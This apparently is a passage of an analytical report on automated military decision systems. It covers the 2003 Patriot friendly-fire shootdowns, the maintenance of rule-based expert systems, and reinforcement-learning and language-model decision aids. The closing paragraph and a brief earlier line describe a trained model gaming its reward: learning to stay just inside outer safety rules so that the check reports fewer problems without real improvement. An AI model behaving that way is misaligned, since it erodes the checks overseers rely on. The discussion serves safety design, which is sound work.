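After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, whose proposal for a movable division of rules had gone untested in the 1990s, led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shootdowns.

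On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that, in Hawley's account, was a false track created by radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the reported missile and found an F/A-18.

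The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named Patriot missiles as one of his main worries.

Under the standby arrangement, a person had to act before a launch. But the command that permitted firing was the same one crews used to get ready, so one person could give permission while believing that the decision to fire was still to come.

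US Central Command described the incident differently. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also detected the jet and took it for a missile aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a faster missile.

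As with ships that share a rule, the second battery's report added little confirmation if interference affected both radars or the same software misread both sets of data. Neither the Post nor Hawley gives a decision time for this incident, but Hawley says that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to control each step.

### A sky full of friendly aircraft

No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, published in April 2003. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked the paper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued that there was never a reason to, since the Iraqi air force was grounded.

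An order not to fire at aircraft would not have saved either aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, notes that Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in the war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Both Patriot crews believed they were doing one of those two things. The computer had misclassified each aircraft as a missile before the rules of engagement applied.

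A useful restriction therefore had to cover tracks labeled as missiles. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so an enemy whose air force stays on the ground is unlikely to fire one. Although nobody could be certain in the first days of the war that the Iraqi air force would stay on the ground, a commander could have required more evidence of a missile than a broad flight profile and a missing identification reply before a battery fired at such a track. This would have increased the risk of losing a radar and its crew to a real missile.

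The Board's task force thought Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions. Its procedures were largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The Army was concerned with this figure rather than the much lower rate per flight, which was about one shootdown in 20,000 (two in 41,000 flights).

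The task force counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. He believed the battery was an enemy missile site. The Los Angeles Times reported that the attack injured no soldiers.

The automatic design also did much of what it was built to do. The task force judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, though Postol wanted to see the data because the Army had greatly overstated Patriot's results in 1991. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the task force had confirmed that the system performed as designed. That may well be true of the Tornado shootdown, where the problem was that the computer correctly applied its criteria to a friendly aircraft that met them.

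### Why the crews trusted the system

An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic engagement logic was adapted from that of Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, and hesitating would have been disastrous. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

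During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army believed the results were excellent. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the Army did not account for it in crew training or battle procedures. Meanwhile, the Army reduced the crews' training and experience. Personnel practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and units learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

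An Army board of inquiry criticised the training because it drilled routines at the expense of judgement. It concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a deadly weapon. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode. The crew may have the authority to stop a launch, but they don't know enough about the system or the situation to recognise when they should.

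He attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, which also appeared among people under time pressure in the experiments described earlier. The term describes the culture of the Patriot units better than it describes the crew's actions in the last minute before the Tornado was hit. That crew checked the track using the only means of identification they had, and the result agreed with the computer. Better training might have taught them to notice that the track was behaving more like an aircraft than a missile, but it could not have given them the picture of the airspace they needed to confirm that suspicion.

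Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory in an e-mail how a crew could stay vigilant through nearly 24 hours of boredom and then one minute of panic. Hawley blames the crews less than the people who, years earlier, had designed a job that few could do well. He has also become less hopeful about training. In his 2007 report he recommended more expert crews, but ten years later he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

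Hawley had argued against routine use of the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he had a stake in the explanation that proved him right. But he had put his warnings in writing before the war, and an officer who investigated the shootdowns told him that they had predicted everything. Hawley himself makes the narrower claim that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of error a system will produce, but not when or how often those errors will occur.

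### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ most obviously on how much time the Patriot crew had. The British Board gives about a minute, and FlightGlobal, drawing partly on a US Central Command report, gives less than a minute. Hawley, in a 2007 report, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different intervals, such as the whole time the missile symbol was on the screen and the time left for a final decision, but neither the Board nor Hawley says so. The difference matters because the crew could have called the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but could hardly have done more than agree or refuse in ten seconds.

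The Board calls the crew fully trained, FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and the Army's board objected to the training standard itself. All three can be right, since a crew may complete a course that doesn't prepare them for the job.

The investigators also gave the causes different weight. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of Mode 4 first among its three shortfalls, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault that had appeared in many exercises. The other two were Patriot's automatic way of operating and the weak links between air-defence systems. Hawley concentrates on automation and training. The emphasis affects the choice of remedy. A reliable transponder would have saved the Tornado without any change to the rules or the crew, but the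 same rules would still have applied to the next aircraft that failed to answer.

The accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown are harder to reconcile. Central Command describes people who misidentified a real aircraft and ordered a launch, whereas Hawley in 2017 describes a false track and a launch that nobody intended. His earlier report said, like Central Command, that the system misclassified the jet. Hawley was close to the Army's investigation and gives by far the more detailed explanation, but his account is one man's published recollection, and the underlying reports are not public.

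Investigators also disagreed about whether the soldiers were at fault. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its published summary gave no details. Hawley says the crews did what they had been trained to do. He adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, a recommendation Hawley thought unjust and a product of hindsight. Central Command decided against any discipline.

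### What changed, and what is known of the results

The quickest change came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each launch, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Hawley judged that this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

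A software change later replaced the standby arrangement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This setting has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but permission to fire no longer depends on an order that can also mean "get ready".

The Army tested a larger package of software fixes, PDB-6, together with a new Fire Coordination Center for each battalion. The center resembled the combat information center of an Aegis ship and would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van if it worked. Hawley's team observed the test. The crews had finished their training events without reaching the required standard, and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, or the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".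 The Army's developers mostly left these problems out when they then asked for permission to release the software.

Training changed less than equipment. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question a classification. Hawley's team also ran a trial course in which experienced operators coached a Patriot unit through deliberate practice on hard cases. The results were good, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The Army kept moving people to new posts before they could become experts.

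DOT&E's *Patriot*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office for the 2013 financial year, independently found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of the two previous versions of the software. The Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators just before the latest test, which probably made the results worse, but losing experts at short notice is also typical of what Hawley describes. A decade after the Tornado shootdown, the office was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target and for exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which would cover the two conditions that had mattered most that night.

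The RAF planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007. The head of Strike Command also recommended a live IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. But the British could not rewrite American software. Although the Board had identified the broad missile criteria as a cause, the published summary contains no recommendation to narrow them. The Board recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

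A lack of later accidents would prove little, because Patriot crews have seldom had to pick out missiles in a sky as crowded with friendly aircraft as it was in 2003. Not every later accident counts against the corrections, either. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It attributes the shootdowns to Kuwait's air defences in general, so the incident cannot show whether the changes to Patriot have worked.

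### How far the case generalises

The Tornado shootdown is a clear example of a fixed rule causing a fatal error in circumstances the rule did not suit. The criteria were broad from the start, to work anywhere, and nobody adjusted them for Iraq, so this is not quite a case of a rule going out of date. The rule was also not the only cause of the crew's deaths. A working transponder would have prevented the launch, and the Board thought that a short delay or a proper data link probably would have too.

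The F/A-18 shootdown is much weaker evidence that outdated rules were at fault. According to Hawley's later account, the system received false data and a commander misunderstood what his order would do. If so, better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might have made no difference. The classification rules may have been at fault if Central Command is correct, but it gave no explanation that would settle the question. There is therefore no good reason to count both incidents as failures of outdated rules.

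Patriot was also not a textbook expert system. Its engagement logic was hard-coded, and the automatic part came from an older weapon rather than from interviews with air-defence officers about the cases they expected to meet. Fixed criteria are dangerous in both kinds of program, but an expert system can, at least in principle, let operators see and change them. An officer preparing a battery for Kuwait could have read an explicit rule and asked why it covered missiles that Iraq was not expected to use. A readable rule would have helped much less in the last minute, when the symbol was already on the screen.

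*Machine Failing* (2024) draws a broader conclusion from the shootdowns, the *Vincennes* and two other cases. It argues that military accidents can begin in software development decades before anyone fires, especially when the people who will use a system have little say in its design. The history of Patriot's automatic mode fits that argument well, but accidents alone cannot show how often software with similar origins works safely. Giving operators more control is also not a sufficient remedy, because people aboard the *Vincennes* made the decision to fire.

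The most useful missing figure is the number of times Patriot crews in 2003 held their fire when the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile. The public summaries from the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board do not include it. If this happened hundreds of times, the operators were catching nearly all of the computer's mistakes, but if it happened only once or twice, they were catching about half at best.

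## Revising the rules and limiting their use

Anyone who changes the rules in an expert system also has to work out how the change interacts with the existing rules. Suppose slow drones begin to attack the invented warship, and its engineers add a rule: IF a track comes from the coast AND flies slower than 120 knots, THEN it is hostile (0.4). This rule can't trigger an engagement recommendation on its own, because the total must exceed 0.80. But a friendly helicopter may also fly slowly from the coast, off its corridor and with a dead transponder. The old rules gave such a helicopter 0.70 and referred it to the operator. The new rule raises the total to $0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.82$, so the system recommends firing, even though the old rules are unchanged and the new one mentions neither IFF nor corridors.

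A new rule can also run in place of an old one. Many engines first run the matching rule with the most conditions, so a new drone rule with four conditions may run before an older three-condition rule that would have radioed a returning flight. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a 1987 technical report, lists rules that apply when they shouldn't or in the wrong order among the usual problems of large rule-based programs, along with behaviour that is unwieldy to change.

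The order in which a rule-based program applies its rules depends on the facts it receives, so a maintainer cannot follow the steps on the page as in a conventional program. *Developing maintainable expert systems using case-based reasoning* (1993) argues that this makes rule bases harder to maintain than ordinary software, and that an update usually requires both a knowledge engineer and a specialist in the subject.

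### Thousands of changes a year at Digital

XCON, the program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, shows how much work revising rules can take. It checked customers' orders, added missing parts and worked out where each component went in the cabinets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. Polit, writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, says it had grown to about 1,000 rules by the time Digital's own staff could maintain it, and later grew to 2,500. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half changed each year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

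That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. In most pairs, the rules cannot affect each other because they deal with different steps of the job, but someone has to know which ones can. Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. Its users might therefore not have noticed a problem. Digital was already rewriting the program in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

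Wright (1993) repeats an estimate from Digital that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year, and says the system's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. This estimate is not independent of the one in the 1987 paper, since Bachant worked on that paper and is also Wright's source.

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers in Digital's first maintenance group were not experts in artificial intelligence, and none of them knew the language XCON used. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. The XCON group had no time to maintain a second system when it arrived, so Digital trained more people through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit doesn't give the size of the group, but a command that copied this programme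 would wait about a year for each new maintainer.

KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history that draws on the early XCON papers, describes how technical editors, the experts who had configured orders by hand, began reviewing the program's output instead. It adds that missing component descriptions remained a problem even when wrong rules had become rare.

Some expert systems need little of this work. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that the knowledge in the chemistry program DENDRAL was fairly static, so its builders could write much of it directly into procedures. Air defence is closer to XCON, whose knowledge kept changing, but changes and errors are harder to discover. Digital designed the products XCON dealt with, so it could find out about a change before the first order arrived, whereas enemies do not announce new equipment. If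 XCON left out a cable, a technician would eventually notice, but an air defence crew may never learn that it misjudged a track.

### What a rule checker can find

Software can search a rule base for certain faults before anyone uses the rules. It compares the IF parts of rules to see which can apply together, compares their conclusions, and traces each condition to a sensor, a person or another rule that could supply the fact.

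| Fault | Example on the invented warship | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | One rule classes any track with a civil IFF reply as civil, and another classes any low track from the coast as a possible threat | A low airliner from the coast gets both labels, or whichever the engine reaches last |
| Redundant rules | Two engineers each add the rule that a silent track is hostile (0.4) | Silence alone now counts for 0.64 |
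| Unreachable rule | A rule lowers the ranking of an aircraft that has reported damage, but nothing ever enters "damage reported" in working memory | An exception that the crew relies on never applies |

A checker will also report many deliberate conflicts, because every exception contradicts the general rule it qualifies. If 190 of 200 warnings concern intended exceptions, the engineer may stop reading before finding the ten real faults. The checker also needs facts about the world to detect some faults. A rule for jet fighters slower than 60 knots will never fire in practice, but the software can't report it unless someone has entered a jet's minimum flying speed.

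The checks compare the ship's rules with one another, so they cannot show whether any rule is true of the aircraft outside. If the rules passed every check and an engineer then swapped the words "hostile" and "friendly" throughout, they would pass again. Patriot's missile criteria in 2003 were broad enough to cover a Tornado coming in to land, and they could have been so without contradicting anything else in the program.

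### Noticing that the rules no longer fit

The simplest precaution is to record the region, enemy equipment, sensors and orders in force that each rule assumes. Bobrow and colleagues observed that explicit rules often omit the limits of the knowledge behind them. A note beside the 30-knot rule for fishing boats might read "assumes that no local fishing boat exceeds 25 knots". The next engineer would then know what to check before changing the threshold.

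Rule authors can record only the assumptions they are aware of, and someone has to keep checking those assumptions. At ten minutes per rule, a yearly check of 6,200 rules takes more than 1,000 hours. Giving each rule an expiry date would prompt the check, but a reviewer with 50 rules expiring on the same day may renew them all unread. If nobody renews them, a ship could lose a rule it needs in the middle of an attack. Letting expired rules advise but not act would limit the damage.

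A command can also count how often operators override the system, although this measures disagreement rather than error. If crews used to reject 3 percent of its recommendations and now reject 12 percent, the cause may be a change in the crews or the traffic rather than in the rules. It is more dangerous if the rules get worse but the rate stays at 3 percent because automation bias keeps operators agreeing with the system.

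Measuring a rule's error rate requires knowing what each track really was. If the rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, a command needs about 400 cases with known outcomes to have a three-in-four chance of detecting the increase, assuming it accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly concluding that the rate has risen. The 11 US Patriot engagements of 2003 are far too few for this.

Even when a war produces many cases, few of their outcomes become known, and those become known late. If a ship holds its fire and the aircraft flies away, the crew may never find out who was in it. If the ship fires, the wreckage may be in deep water or behind enemy lines. Someone may then record the track as "hostile, destroyed" on the same evidence that led the system to recommend firing, so a mistaken shot would count as a success in the statistics. A missing friendly aircraft usually leads to an inquiry, but the public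 findings on the Tornado took more than a year.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Such reports would show how some decisions turned out. To measure an error rate, they would have to cover ordinary decisions as well as disasters, including those in which a crew held its fire.

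Simulated scenarios give quicker results. Engineers can replay a day's traffic with every fifth transponder switched off, with a ceasefire in force, or with drones in place of jets, and they know what each track is because they put it there. They can also rerun the whole set after every revision. This should catch the helicopter that the drone rule pushed over 0.80, provided that the set includes a silent helicopter.

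Test scenarios can omit the same situations as the rules, because people have to imagine both. A team that never thought of missiles on cargo aircraft will have neither a rule nor a test for them. Even if 300 simulated encounters produce no error, the true error rate for encounters of that kind could be as high as 1 percent, and the rate for other kinds would remain unknown. Engineers who keep using the same 300 encounters will gradually adjust the rules to suit them, so a separate group should withhold some encounters from them.

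A system can refer unusual cases to a person even if nobody predicted them. It stores the range of each measurement recorded in trials and hands over any track with a value outside those ranges. This check takes little computation, but it misses odd combinations of values. For example, trials might include helicopters at 80 knots and jets at 38,000 feet. A balloon drifting at 80 knots and 38,000 feet would then be inside both ranges, though it resembles nothing in the trials. The check also misses familiar measurements whose meaning has changed.

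Stricter limits catch more strange tracks but also refer more ordinary ones to the crew. If the system checks ten independent measurements and treats the rarest 1 percent of values on each as out of range, it will refer nearly 10 percent of normal traffic ($1 - 0.99^{10} = 0.096$). Referrals also tend to arrive together, because a change in the weather, the radar or the enemy's equipment affects many tracks at once. The crew then receives many cases when it understands the situation least.

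### Changing values in battle and rules between battles

In his 1994 plan for air defence, Hawley dealt with the difference between quick and careful revision. He arranged the steps from Sheridan's account of what supervisors of machines do (plan, monitor, intervene, learn and teach) into two loops.

In the fast loop, Monitor-Intervene, operators make adjustments during a battle, such as changing a rule's values or handing rules over to the machine. The slow loop, Learn-Teach, runs over several battles, as planners look for failures that recur against a particular class of threat and write new rules during a lull. Planners would not have to wait for a software release, because much of the firing doctrine would consist of rules instead of ordinary code.

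The division makes sense because the two loops work from different amounts of evidence. Suppose two of the first six drones in an attack get through. A defence that normally lets through one drone in ten would let through at least two of the first six in about 11 percent of such attacks. An operator who lowers the engagement threshold in response may be reacting to bad luck, while increasing the risk of firing on the next silent helicopter. Planners who have seen 60 drones can judge better, but by then any fault has affected ten times as many drones.

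The slow loop also depends on an enemy who allows a lull, and on having the right people available. If the 1993 paper on maintenance is right, Hawley's planners would normally need a knowledge engineer to work with them, and Digital's experience suggests that training one takes a year. The fast loop can make the planners' work harder, because if crews keep adjusting values to get around a bad rule, the results look acceptable and the planners have no reason to replace it. Operators should therefore log each adjustment with their reason for it, and it should expire at the end of the watch unless someone renews it. Hawley's team never tested either loop.

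### Who may change a rule

On an Aegis ship, the captain approves the doctrine statements. A larger force also has to decide which changes a single ship may make. A sensible principle is to let people restrict the system faster than they can extend it. A watch officer might be allowed to reduce an engagement rule to a recommendation immediately, while a change that lets the system fire at more tracks would need approval from a captain or a central office. Restriction is also risky, because a crew that has to ask for permission may fire too late, as Patriot crews might have done after the F/A-18 shootdown.

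A correction that works on one ship can cause an error on another. Suppose the crew of a ship near an oil field gets tired of false alarms about the oil company's aircraft and adds a rule that classes slow, silent tracks below 3,000 feet as harmless. The rule is right for those waters, but the ship shares its track labels by data link with a second ship 60 miles away, whose crew is looking for slow, silent drones. The second crew sees "harmless" and reasonably assumes it means what it meant in training. Sailors who move between the two ships will face the same confusion.

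Central control avoids this but leaves a known fault on every ship while an office tests the correction. It also removes local differences that make a fleet harder for an enemy to predict. A compromise would keep the meaning of shared labels the same everywhere but let each ship decide how to respond to them. The ship near the oil field would still label those tracks "unidentified" but would stop sounding an alarm for them.

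The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires the services to verify and test a system again after they change it. They must repeat earlier tests to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features, and test any new operating state the change creates. The directive also calls for realistic tests that allow for an adversary who adapts.

A software release has a date and a version number, so officials can easily tell when it calls for new tests. A ceasefire or a new kind of drone can make old test results useless without any change to the code, so retesting depends on someone deciding that conditions differ too much from those of the original tests. It is also unclear whether a captain who edits a doctrine statement is changing the weapon or only using it. Requiring a full test for every edit would keep crews from adapting in time, but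 requiring none would mean a crew could change when its ship fires without any outside check. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only ranks plans for a headquarters.

### Whether learned models remove the problem

With a learned model, nobody has to edit thousands of rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. The resulting policy assigns an action to each situation.

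In *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 reinforcement learning decision aids from eight NATO countries. They classed 14 as theoretical and six as proofs of concept. None had reached field tests or operational use, and more than half of the articles contained no empirical evaluation of the policy. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, and the eight countries do not include the United States, so secret or American systems may be further along. Even so, the review is weak support for the idea that reinforcement learning has solved the problem of adapting to change.

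To revise a policy when the enemy adopts a new drone, engineers have to model the drone in the simulator and train the policy again. In one project in the review, a policy for a reconnaissance drone and an artillery battery needed about two million simulated time steps to become proficient. Computers can run those steps easily, but to model the new drone realistically, engineers need the same scarce evidence they would need to write a new rule. Every project in the review had built its own simulator, partly because most military simulators are too slow for this kind of training or have no suitable connection to a learning program.

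Learned policies are even harder to adapt to new orders. According to Schadd and colleagues, designers usually combine aims such as protecting civilians, completing the mission and saving resources into one weighted score. A ceasefire changes the weights, so the policy needs retraining, whereas an officer can switch off an engagement rule in seconds. Only one of the 20 articles treated the goal itself as uncertain. A policy may also earn a high score in a way its designers never intended, much as a rule may apply when it shouldn't.

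The clearest advantage of rules is that an officer can read and dispute each one, which is not possible with a neural network. The review found almost no work on explaining policies to the people who would use them. One exception is a dashboard for a tool that advises soldiers on crossing terrain with a map or a compass. Users can alter the tool's assumptions, retrain it and see which action it recommends in different situations. The review also cites a RAND study of air operations planning, which recommended a separate learned agent for each step instead of a single agent for the whole process, partly because simpler agents may be easier to explain.

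Rules and trained models are more evenly matched on unfamiliar cases. A rule with a 300-knot threshold does not apply to an aircraft at 290 knots, while a trained model may treat the two speeds as nearly the same and respond sensibly. But the model can also generalize a pattern incorrectly, and it will usually produce some recommendation for any input. A rule whose conditions are not met produces no conclusion, which the crew can at least notice.

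Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets in the US military's Maven Smart System. However, they found little research on fitting such models into armies' step-by-step planning procedures.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment in reconnaissance images. When an analyst asks a question, the program searches the official manuals and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer with citations. Updating the assistant requires uploading a new manual but not retraining the model. After an upload, the program discards its saved search results so that analysts don't receive passages from the old edition.

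Analysts can also correct the assistant in ordinary language. When an analyst rejects an answer and leaves a comment, the program turns the comment into a standing instruction for later questions. In a test, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and got them within two turns. The program can apply up to 15 such instructions, which in effect form a small rule base. One analyst might write "always name the most likely radar" and another "never name a radar without two matching features". The two instructions would conflict if an image showed only one matching feature, and no inference engine settles which one the model follows.

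In a pilot study, the assistant matched the score of four analysts, 8 out of 10, on a test of basic knowledge about antennas and radio waves. It took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts, who had the manual, took 26.5 on average. Ten questions are too few to show that the assistant is as accurate as the analysts, and the manual covers the material tested. The analysts have not yet worked with the assistant in a trial, so nobody knows how it affects their reports or what they would do with its answer about a radar that is not in any manual.

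A cautious version of the combination Park and colleagues propose would constrain a trained model with a small set of explicit rules. The model would recommend an action, and a rule would block it if, for example, the target had given a valid civil IFF reply. Twenty such rules form only 190 pairs, which people can check by hand. Engineers can also retrain the model without rewriting the rules.

| Approach | Updating | Inspection | Unfamiliar cases |
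|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Quick to edit, slow to check against the other rules | Single rules are readable, but their interactions are hard to follow | The usual conclusion if the conditions match, otherwise none |
| Reinforcement learning | New simulator or reward, then retraining and testing | Mostly by trying out cases | Some recommendation for almost any input |
| Language model with official manuals | New manual or written correction | Source passages are visible, the model's processing is not | A fluent answer that may rest on the wrong passage |
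| Trained model inside explicit rules | Both parts need upkeep | The limits are readable, the model is not | The rules block only the errors their authors foresaw |

The outer rules should test the sensor readings directly. If they test the label that the model has given a track, they will not catch a wrong label. The Tornado, for example, had already been misclassified as a missile before the rules of engagement applied. Even when the rules test sensor readings, the civil IFF rule would still have no signal to check if an aircraft's transponder were dead.

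The outer rules can also provide an early warning. If they blocked 1 percent of the model's proposals last month and block 6 percent now, either the model or the situation has changed, and staff can see this without waiting for the outcome of an engagement. The warning is less reliable if engineers reward the model in training for proposals that the rules accept. The model may then learn to stay just inside the limits, and the rules will block fewer proposals even though the proposals are no safer.
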